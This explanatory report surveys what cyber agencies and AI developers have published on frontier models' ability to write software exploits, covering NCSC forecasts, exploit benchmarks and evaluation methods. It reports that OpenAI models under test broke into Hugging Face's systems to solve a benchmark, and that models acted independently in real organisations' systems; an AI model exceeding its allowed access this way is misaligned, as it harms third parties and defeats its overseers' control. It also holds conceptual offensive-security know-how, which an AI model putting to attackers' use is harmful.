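# What governments and AI developers have published about AI's ability to write software exploits

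## What is an exploit, and what would it mean for AI to help write one?

A software exploit is code, or specially made input, that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner never authorised, such as reading private files or taking over the computer. Criminals and intelligence services write exploits to break into systems. Security testers write them to learn which flaws need fixing first. Until recently, only a small number of specialists could do the harder part of this work. AI models that can write and run code may be changing that. Since 2024, cyber agencies, government AI institutes and AI developers have published findings on whether the most capable models can write working exploits, and whether using them helps attackers get further.

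### Vulnerabilities, zero-days and n-days

Suppose a cinema chain sells tickets online, and its programmers forgot to check that each order is for at least one ticket. A customer who orders minus two tickets would receive the price of two as a refund. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that could let someone make software do what it should not, and the order for minus two tickets is the exploit.

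As long as the maker of the ticket software doesn't know about the missing check, the flaw is a zero-day, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker announces the flaw and sends every cinema an update, it becomes an n-day, a publicly known flaw that usually has a fix but can still be used against any cinema that has not installed it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day by whether the software's provider knows of the flaw, while *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, defines it by whether a fix exists. A flaw that the maker knows about but has not fixed is therefore a zero-day only under the NCSC's definition.

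In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, written at the AI developer Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue that n-days are in some ways the more dangerous kind, even though a fix exists, because the fix points to the flaw. Anyone who compares the cinema's old software with the update will see a new line requiring at least one ticket, and can guess that the old version accepts fewer. Attackers can then try to use the flaw against owners who have yet to update, during what Xiao and colleagues call the "patch gap". The NCSC reported in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days.

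### Finding a flaw and building the exploit

In most software that matters, finding a flaw and using it are separate jobs. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives an example. Vulnerability discovery there means reading through a large body of code to find a line that could corrupt the computer's memory, and exploit development means working out exactly which input corrupts the memory in a useful way. An attacker needs both, but someone else may already have done one of them, as with every n-day.

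A model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, or the reverse. Epoch AI judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, was a clear advance in exploit development. Its advantage in finding flaws was harder to establish, because earlier models already did that well. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join the pieces into complete attacks.

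In practice, finding flaws and exploiting them overlap. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models 898 tasks, each built on a known flaw that the model had to exploit. Mythos Preview broke into the target in 226 of them, but in 69 of those it used a route other than the assigned flaw. Skill at exploits also makes discovery more useful to defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and not a false alarm.

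### From a crash to control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes the stages of exploit development as a ladder. On the bottom rung, the attacker gets the program to run the faulty line of code. On the next, the program misbehaves, typically by crashing, which means it reaches a state from which it cannot continue and stops. For example, the cinema's whole site might go down because a customer typed a word where the order form expects a number. Crashing a hospital's booking system on purpose could do real harm, but a crash alone gives the attacker no control over the program.

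The middle rungs turn the accident into something dependable, a way to read or change parts of the program's memory at will. At the top is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code in the target program. For the cinema, that would mean a stranger running his own software on the ticket server, with the customer records in reach. (The refund trick never gets near this, and it is still an exploit. Arbitrary code execution is the strongest common result, not the only one that counts.)

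Researchers disagree about how much an attack must achieve to count as an "exploit". Epoch AI's example counts a deliberate crash as one possible result of an exploit. Lee and Brumley object to tests that score a crash as success, because the hard part comes afterwards. Their May 2026 results, on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, support this objection. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the flaw and caused a crash, but only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, achieved arbitrary code execution, and on a single flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not one of the eight, did so on 18. A claim that a model "exploited" some percentage of flaws therefore means little unless the reader knows what result the testers required.

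### Why hardened targets are difficult

A hardened target is software or a network with its normal protections switched on and well maintained. Many of these protections are designed on the assumption that flaws will always exist, and are meant to make those flaws hard to use. One type randomly changes where a program stores things in memory each time it starts, so an attacker cannot know their locations in advance. Another places a secret value in memory and checks whether it has changed, which would reveal tampering. A third, the sandbox, isolates part of a program so that an attacker who takes over that part does not control the rest.

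Each protection adds a problem that the attacker has to solve, and the solutions have to work together, in order, on a running program whose exact internal state the attacker can only partly see. A small mistake usually causes a crash that gives no clue to what went wrong. Wang and colleagues note that exploitation has stayed hard for human researchers through decades of study, and prices reflect that difficulty. Google pays 10,000 dollars to the first person to submit a working exploit against the deployed version of the Chrome component that Lee and Brumley used, even where the flaw is already public. The time needed depends on who does the work. A study of 200 zero-day vulnerabilities by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, found a median of 22 days from an exploitable flaw to a working exploit, according to Threatpost. That figure is for professionals and doesn't show what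 a beginner could manage.

Protections hold up fairly well against AI too, though not completely. Wang and colleagues ran seven models against targets with the protections off, and the models produced 369 successful exploits. When the team reran the successful tasks with the standard protections on, 69 succeeded. Each model had one time-limited attempt per task, so chance probably accounts for some of the failures, but a drop of four fifths is too large to be explained by chance alone. A model's score on unprotected software is therefore rather weak evidence of how it would do against a well-maintained system.

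Only the update would have helped the cinema. None of these protections would have, because its software was running its code as written.

### Uplift, autonomous capability and observed misuse

"AI can help write exploits" can mean three different things. The first is autonomous capability, where a model does the work alone. The second is observed misuse, where investigators have seen attackers using a model to write exploits. The third is uplift, where a person achieves more with AI, or works faster, than they would with the tools they would otherwise use. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as a comparison between people who have a model and a baseline such as internet access without AI. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because even a search engine gives uplift over having no tools at all.

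A model with a low test score can provide more uplift than one with a high score, as an invented example shows. Suppose a strong model solves 80 of 100 exploit-writing tasks alone. An expert solves 85 in a week without AI and 87 in a week with the strong model, because she could already do most of what it can do, and checking its work takes up the time it saves. Her uplift is two tasks. A weak model solves 15 tasks alone, and a novice without AI solves none. In a week with the weak model, which explains error messages and suggests what to try next, the novice solves 25, including some that the model failed alone because of an obstacle any person could get past. His uplift is 25 tasks.

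If the novice had the strong model instead, he could in principle finish 80 tasks by starting it and waiting. As models' autonomous capability rises, so does the minimum uplift they give the least skilled people, provided those people can use them without safeguards. The expert might also gain by running a hundred copies at once, which the example leaves out.

Real assessments also show that the gain depends on the person. In January 2024 the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* rated the likely gain in malware and exploits as minimal for organised crime groups and as moderate, "from low base", for novices. Someone who starts near zero can improve a lot and still be unable to exploit a hardened target. A randomised trial by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, also suggests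 that novices gain more. On the easiest attack, the gain was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people, though most of the trial's differences were not statistically significant.

Observed misuse may not involve uplift, because a skilled attacker could use a model for convenience, on work they would have finished anyway. A model may also be able to write exploits for months before anyone catches an attacker using it.

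### Three kinds of evidence

An intelligence judgement is a conclusion that government analysts reach by weighing everything available to them. For the NCSC that means classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The analysts express the result in a fixed vocabulary, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) translates into approximate probabilities:

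| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% and above |

The guidance recommends words over exact figures because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. When the NCSC wrote in 2025 that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" to improve their exploit development, among other things, it was expressing its analysts' confidence, not a count of cases. Such judgements can draw on intelligence about what hostile states do in secret, and can include forecasts. Outsiders cannot check the classified evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust the analysts.

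A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under set conditions, and other researchers can repeat it if the testers publish enough detail. Bengio and colleagues point out that a score may be too high because the test material was in the model's training data, or too low because the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Most evaluations also test skills separately, while a real attack needs all of them in sequence. Testers often turn safeguards off, too. Wang and colleagues did so for their main results, which therefore describe the model's ability rather than what an ordinary customer would have got from it. When they restored OpenAI's default filters, the filters blocked every one of GPT-5.5's exploit attempts.

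A threat report is a company's account of malicious use of its products that it detected. It is the only one of the three that publicly describes real attackers, but it covers only the customers the company noticed and chose to write about. The company can't see what an attacker does with a downloaded open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run. Threat reports are also weak evidence about whether AI is causing more attacks. Bengio and colleagues warn that a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI or from better detection.

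Seven bodies publish most of this evidence:

- The NCSC, part of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, issues intelligence judgements on cyber threats to the UK.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does comparable testing from within the Department of Commerce.
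- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, publishes both test results and threat reports.
- Anthropic does the same for its Claude models.
- Google tests its Gemini models, and its security analysts also track attackers across the wider internet.
- The *International AI Safety Report* runs no tests of its own. A writing team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews existing research, with advice from a panel that more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated.

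Some of these bodies are connected. AISI staff serve in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, and AISI commissioned the trial that Aguirre and colleagues ran. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote *ExploitGym* with the academics who designed it. Two of these publishers can therefore agree because they share a source.

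## What have national cyber agencies concluded?

Britain's NCSC has published three assessments of how AI changes cyber attacks, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026, each covering roughly the next two years. Readers can compare its analysts' forecasts with what happened and see where the analysts changed their minds.

### January 2024: a small gain for skilled attackers

In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI was likely to help with exploit development by making existing techniques more efficient. It expected the work to still depend on human experts, which would limit any gain, and thought the gain was highly likely to go to attackers who were already capable. The NCSC was more concerned about phishing, because a chatbot could write convincing emails for attackers whose own spelling and grammar would have revealed the scam.

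"The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat", published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in January 2024, sorts attackers into three groups and rates how much AI would help each group at each stage of an attack. The ratings rise from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift". Malware and exploits share a single rating for each group. Novices are rated at moderate uplift, while organised criminals, capable but less wealthy states, and companies that sell to states are rated at minimal uplift. The most capable states are given a "realistic possibility of uplift". Taken literally, that means a slightly less than even chance of a gain one step larger than the novices'.

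These ratings don't fit the written judgement very well. That judgement was that any gain would go to attackers who were already capable, but the ratings show novices gaining more than organised criminals. The NCSC did not explain the mismatch. Perhaps the ratings count crude malware by novices, while the written judgement refers to exploits for serious targets.

The analysts expected a shortage of good training data to limit attackers. They judged that a model could produce malware that gets past current security filters, but only if it was trained on high-quality exploit data. They saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had collected enough malware to train such a model. Other attackers would have to wait until they could get better data or better models.

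The forecast also explicitly assumed that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" within the two years. The NCSC used the term to mean systems that transform society, such as a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. It warned that a breakthrough could have significant implications, particularly for zero-day exploits. At the launch, Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary".

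### May 2025: known flaws come first

Sixteen months later, exploit development had gone from a minor part of the NCSC's forecast to the main one. The NCSC judged that the most significant AI development in cyber security would highly likely come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, which it treated as one activity.

In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws (n-days), leading to more attacks on unpatched systems. AI would also almost certainly shorten the already brief time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. The agency thought this was highly likely to increase the threat to critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water supply. It was especially concerned about operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery,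 where security is often weaker.

They were nearly as confident about zero-days, but only for skilled attackers who could either fine-tune a model (train an existing one further for a particular job) or build their own. AI would highly likely make these attackers better at finding and exploiting zero-days. In the near term, only highly capable states would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations. Almost everyone else would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

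The NCSC expected this capability to spread through the criminal market. Skilled criminals would look for ways around the safeguards on available models, then sell the resulting capability as a service. The NCSC expected novices who bought the service to become more capable, though from a low starting point, and to use it for opportunistic information gathering and disruption. It did not predict that they would write their own exploits.

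The NCSC considered it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks in the period to 2027, because skilled people would need to stay in the loop. It expected them to keep experimenting with automating individual steps, including the exploitation of flaws. The assessment's introduction also states that "Technical surprise is likely", which on the NCSC's scale means a 55–75% chance that developments would surprise its analysts.

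### How much the probability words commit the NCSC to

The table sets the main judgements from both assessments side by side, with the official range behind each word.

| Date | Judgement | Confidence | Assumption or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI makes existing exploit-writing techniques more efficient | Likely (55–75%) | No breakthrough in transformative AI |
| January 2024 | The gain goes only to attackers who are already capable | Highly likely (80–90%) | The work still needs human experts |
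| January 2024 | The most capable states hold enough malware to train a model that evades detection | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | The model needs high-quality exploit data |
| May 2025 | AI makes attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027 | Almost certain (95% and above) | None stated |
| May 2025 | The time from disclosure to exploitation shrinks further | Almost certain (95% and above) | None stated |
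| May 2025 | AI improves skilled attackers' work on zero-days | Highly likely (80–90%) | They can fine-tune models or build their own |
| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 | Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | Defences lag behind or do not change |
| May 2025 | Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely (25–35%) | Skilled people need to stay in the loop |

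The NCSC is most confident in its least specific forecasts. It says AI will "almost certainly" shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, but not by how much, so the forecast would be correct even if the reduction were small. Its confidence rose from "likely" in the earlier assessment to "almost certain" in 2025, but the 2025 claim is narrower because it covers only known flaws.

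The NCSC judged it unlikely that anyone would build a fully automated attack before the end of 2027. "Unlikely" here means a probability of about 30%, higher than the word suggests in ordinary speech. If someone does build one by then, that alone won't show that the NCSC's estimate was wrong.

The words also lose precision as other people repeat them. In June 2026 Richard Horne, Cameron's successor, gave a lecture at RUSI, a defence think tank in London. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology. RUSI's own summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, uses "likely" instead, which lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75% on the official scale.

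### 2026: from forecasts to warnings

In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the British government sent business leaders an open letter. Ministers cited AISI's estimate that model capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, but recommended the same precautions as for ordinary attacks, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* quotes Horne telling the NCSC's annual conference that frontier AI was "rapidly enabling discovery and exploitation of existing vulnerabilities at scale". Officials in a UK government unit that the NCSC helps to run wrote in a case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had brought "a step-change in cyber capabilities".

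The NCSC also wrote a post with AISI on how defenders could use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists the uses as hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The two bodies advised laying the foundations now, so that defenders keep an advantage as models improve. The NCSC itself thinks many organisations will probably not manage this in time. In 2025 it saw only a remote chance, 5% at most, that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027.

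NCSC statements have differed in how hopeful they are about defence. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Six weeks later, in its annual review, the NCSC said the "structural advantage" would remain with defenders because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. The two positions are compatible, because Chismon was describing the present, while the NCSC was describing an advantage that defenders have to work for and that it said was "not a given".

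The annual review came out on 3 November. Horne expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, and his explanation was close to the 2025 assessment. He said AI allowed people to find and exploit long-tolerated flaws at a scale "once unimaginable", but had not created new ways to attack. As evidence, he pointed to single updates that fix hundreds of flaws, and to more than a thousand fixes in one month for Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. These are signs of faster discovery, mostly by people who want to fix the flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

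The review also contained forecasts to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the agency rated it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. The NCSC named China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure. Yet according to its figures for the year to August 2026, most successful attacks relied on fairly ordinary methods, which were exploiting known flaws in internet-facing systems, using stolen credentials or deceiving staff.

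In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the review's chapter on the subject, the NCSC considered AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the full successor to the 2025 assessment, extends the forecast period to 2028.

On 24 November the NCSC reported its first clear increase in AI-assisted attacks, which had been rising across several sectors since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software that professional testers had built to automate their own work. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no capabilities a typical attacker lacked. Three weeks earlier, Martin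 had noted that exploitation overall had not risen. These findings can both be true if attackers are using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway.

The strongest language came a week later, after AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken through a simulated company network with no deliberately planted flaws. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency told organisations that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were now likely out of date and that they should patch exposed systems within hours instead of days.

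The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some proportion of British company networks, particularly those without basic protections. That phrase is not on the official scale for expressing probability, but it would roughly cover the range from just under 50% to 75%. The NCSC also warned against treating the result from a simulated network as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. That network had no security team to notice the intrusion. The NCSC expected real organisations to be able to detect such attacks, though detection would only help those that responded in time.

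### Which of the 2025 judgements have lasted

The judgement about known flaws has held up best. It closely matches the NCSC's own observation in November 2026 that attackers were using AI against old weaknesses, faster and more cheaply. The advice to install fixes within hours also fits the forecast that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation would keep shrinking, although the advice doesn't measure that time.

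The condition attached to zero-days has held up less well. In 2025 the analysts tied AI's help with zero-days to attackers who could fine-tune or build a model. The models that have since done best at writing exploits in tests, including Mythos Preview, are general-purpose, and no attacker had to train them. The NCSC now thinks open models will likely match the ability of the December models during 2027, which would make that ability available to people who could never have built a model themselves. So far, though, the agency has reported AI-assisted attackers using known weaknesses, not zero-days.

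In its 2024 forecast, the agency made a related mistake about where the danger would come from. It reserved its concern about AI and zero-day exploits for a breakthrough that would transform society. Large gains in exploit writing came instead through successive releases of commercial models, whether or not those models count as transformative AI. However, the gains came after the two-year forecast period had ended, about three months after in the case of Mythos Preview.

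Events have most challenged the judgement about automation. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real organisations' systems during security tests. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as acting independently, and quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calling the events a "serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose". In most cases the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords, which fall short of the "advanced" attacks in the forecast. The December result was more sophisticated, but it came from a simulated network that nobody was defending.

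Neither event is quite what the NCSC called unlikely. But its reason, that skilled people would need to stay involved, now looks wrong when the strongest models attack poorly defended networks. It may still be right when a network has an alert security team.

The 2025 judgement on critical systems is harder to compare with later ones because the claims differ. The 2025 judgement was that there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable if defences lagged. The 2026 judgement was that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI against those systems at all. The second claim is easier to satisfy because an attack can fail, so the change in wording does not show that the odds of the same outcome have doubled.

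### Other agencies in the Five Eyes

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the NCSC and its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They wrote that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk", and that it was already making intrusions more efficient and helping attackers identify weaknesses. They went further on timing than the NCSC had in its 2025 assessment, writing that "The timeline is not years, it is months." *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes such a statement as rare.

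That forecast has come partly true. In September, three months after it was made, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but Martin found no comparable rise in attacks and noted that it was still unclear what the "fundamental transformation" would consist of. In the fifth month, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks on familiar weaknesses, which is a real change in the threat but not obviously a transformation.

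New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (23 April 2026) that frontier models had demonstrated that they could discover vulnerabilities, which malicious people could then use to exploit systems faster and at greater scale. This treats discovery as the models' demonstrated ability and exploitation as something attackers do with the results. Britain's agency of the same name has grouped vulnerability research and exploit development together since 2025. The difference matters to defenders because, if models only find flaws, a shortage of skilled exploit writers still limits how many of those flaws attackers can use.

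By 18 June, New Zealand's NCSC had issued guidance on the flaws themselves in *Frontier AI* (2026), where it still referred to models discovering vulnerabilities. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, the agency advised that effective security controls remained the best defence against AI exploits and suggested that developers use AI to check their own code before releasing it.

The agencies agree almost completely on practical advice. All of them expect AI to speed up attacks, and all recommend established precautions over new ones. They differ mainly in how specific their forecasts are. The British assessments give dated forecasts with probabilities, the Five Eyes statement gives only a rough timescale ("months"), and the New Zealand guidance describes a change in the threat without odds or a deadline. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.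 Britain's NCSC signed the joint statement, and the alliance exists to share intelligence, so its members may well be reasoning from the same reports.

### Judging conclusions when the evidence is secret

Pat McFadden, then a British cabinet minister, said when he presented the 2025 assessment that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. The government published only the conclusions, without naming any attacker, describing any exploit or giving a count of cases. The 2024 text is similar.

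Some of the NCSC's reasoning holds up without the intelligence. The n-day forecast follows from facts anyone can check. Attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs, many owners are slow to install fixes, and in tests models can already exploit known flaws. By contrast, no public evidence bears on the judgement about states' private malware collections, which the NCSC itself put at slightly less than even odds.

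The analysts' track record is short, and many of their forecasts are hard to score because they predict the direction of a change but not its size. On the evidence so far, they have predicted well what attackers would do with AI, but models have been able to work alone sooner, and their users have needed less expertise, than the analysts expected. The 2028 forecasts are therefore worth taking seriously, and the developments they describe may come earlier than predicted.

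Spending is another, weaker sign of how seriously officials take their own warnings. Martin reports £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across British infrastructure, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The government had already tried frontier models on its own live systems, where they found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. An agency that receives money to counter a threat has a reason to emphasise it, but these potential problems were in the government's own networks.

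## How is a model's ability to write exploits tested?

Tests of models are easier to check than an NCSC forecast because testers often publish the tasks and rules along with the scores. The rules can greatly change a score. In May 2026, two research teams both reported results for the model Mythos Preview on flaws in the same part of Google's Chrome browser, with that software's main protections switched on. The model fully exploited 44% of the flaws under one team's rules and 9% under the other's.

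### Four kinds of test

The most artificial kind of test is the capture-the-flag task. The organisers prepare a small system with a weakness in it and hide a string of text, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. The model gets access to the system and succeeds if it submits the string. In *CVE-Bench*, a talk about a benchmark he built from real flaws, Daniel Kang describes these tasks as essentially training exercises for security professionals. They are easy to score, and the results are hard to dispute. But the organisers make sure that each task has a solution, and the tasks usually involve much less code than real software does. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 tasks from four professional competitions. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated it, meaning that the model scored so near the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish it from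 a better one.

N-day benchmarks use publicly known flaws in real software. The testers rebuild the version from before the fix, usually describe the flaw to the model, and ask it to show that it can use the flaw. The required proof varies. CyberGym, with 1,507 flaws, requires only a crash, while Kang's CVE-Bench requires one of eight kinds of damage to a website, such as reading its private files. In most of these benchmarks, the model doesn't have to find the flaw and nobody is defending the target. Because the flaws are public, there is also a higher risk of contamination, where a model scores higher because of what it saw in training.

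A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers. The model gets a starting point and an objective, such as taking over the whole network, and has to find and carry out every step in between. Testers count the steps it completes or record whether it reaches the objective. AISI relies heavily on this kind of test. Ranges are a limited measure of exploit writing because a model can complete some steps by taking advantage of carelessly configured machines, and make a lot of progress without writing a difficult exploit. Ranges may also lack defenders, and the one behind the NCSC's December warning had none.

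In the most realistic tests, a model attacks real products while specialists watch. The security company Irregular runs one called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the model gets real software or hardware and a concrete objective, with no planted flaws or planned route, and may have to discover a new flaw to succeed. Specialists can also direct a model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in such sessions the model broke into hardened browsers through previously unknown flaws.

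This is the closest a test comes to a real attack, but the results are hard to turn into a number. Targets differ, testers cannot publish unfixed flaws, and readers can't easily tell how much the specialists contributed. Anthropic first measured Mythos Preview by having it search for zero-days. Cheng and colleagues call such exercises helpful for showcasing a model, but wanted benchmarks that could measure it precisely. No public exploit benchmark was hard enough to do this when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, but two appeared the following month.

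### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench from 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw, its fix and ordinary debugging tools. It has 300 turns, each a round of thinking plus one use of a tool. V8's protections stay on, as in a real browser.

Lee and Brumley divide their ladder into 16 steps: two for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the flaw, four for control of memory inside V8's sandbox, five for what the attacker can learn or change outside it, and two for taking over the program. An automated checker tests every step without human or AI judgment. To test whether an exploit can read memory at will, for example, it puts a random secret in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. The exploit earns credit only if it succeeds in all three attempts, each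 with a different secret. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, which may work once by luck or by copying, and none of them earned credit.

For each stage, the table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model completed at least one step in any of three runs.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | Arbitrary code execution | Average cost per run |
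|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

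GPT-5.5's single success at arbitrary code execution is not in the table because it came in a separate trial, where the model worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Bugcrowd, the security-testing company where Brumley also works, credits GPT-5.5 with bypassing the sandbox on around half of the flaws. In the paper, it got outside the sandbox on at most two, so Bugcrowd's figure probably refers to the stage before escape.

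The publicly available models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format, and made little progress on flaws in V8's compiler. Lee and Brumley think this is because compiler flaws require reasoning about many stages that affect one another. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both types. Lee and Brumley also think the weaker models lacked ability rather than time, because their failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left instead of clustering at the limit.

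An exploit that succeeds on ExploitBench may still fail in a real attack. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work on a slightly different version of V8 or get past software that watches for intruders.

Anthropic provided free credits for the use of its models. According to the paper, it had no part in the measurements or their interpretation, and Lee and Brumley conducted all the experiments alone. But Cheng and colleagues, writing at Anthropic a week later, say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Automatic grading limits how much it could matter who ran the models. But the transcripts of Mythos Preview, unlike those of the public models, are not open to everyone, so outsiders are least able to check the most important result.

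### ExploitGym

ExploitGym is much larger. Of its 898 flaws, 520 come from ordinary programs in 161 open-source projects, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix, which is almost the reverse of the help ExploitBench provides. It has one two-hour attempt, and in the main results the protections are turned off.

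The test gives no partial credit. The model must submit a secret string that it can reach only by running code it has no permission to run. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the model used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 obtained the string 210 times, but only 120 of those counted.

Wang and colleagues checked the judges against 58 attempts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans on all 58. A judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. Mythos Preview was scored only by the Claude judge, so its total may be slightly too high. Judges also can't keep a model inside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym without safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to try to solve the benchmark, according to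 Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026).

| Model | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) | Total (of 898) | Total with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
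| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview came first overall, but GPT-5.5 was better at exploiting the kernel, a skill Wang and colleagues consider the strongest sign of advanced ability. Kernel exploits are hard to write because every program on the computer shares the kernel's memory, which makes its layout difficult to predict, and because many kernel flaws can be exploited only if two events happen at the right moment.

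Low scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Refusals count as failures, so a low score can reflect a model's refusals as well as the limits of its ability.

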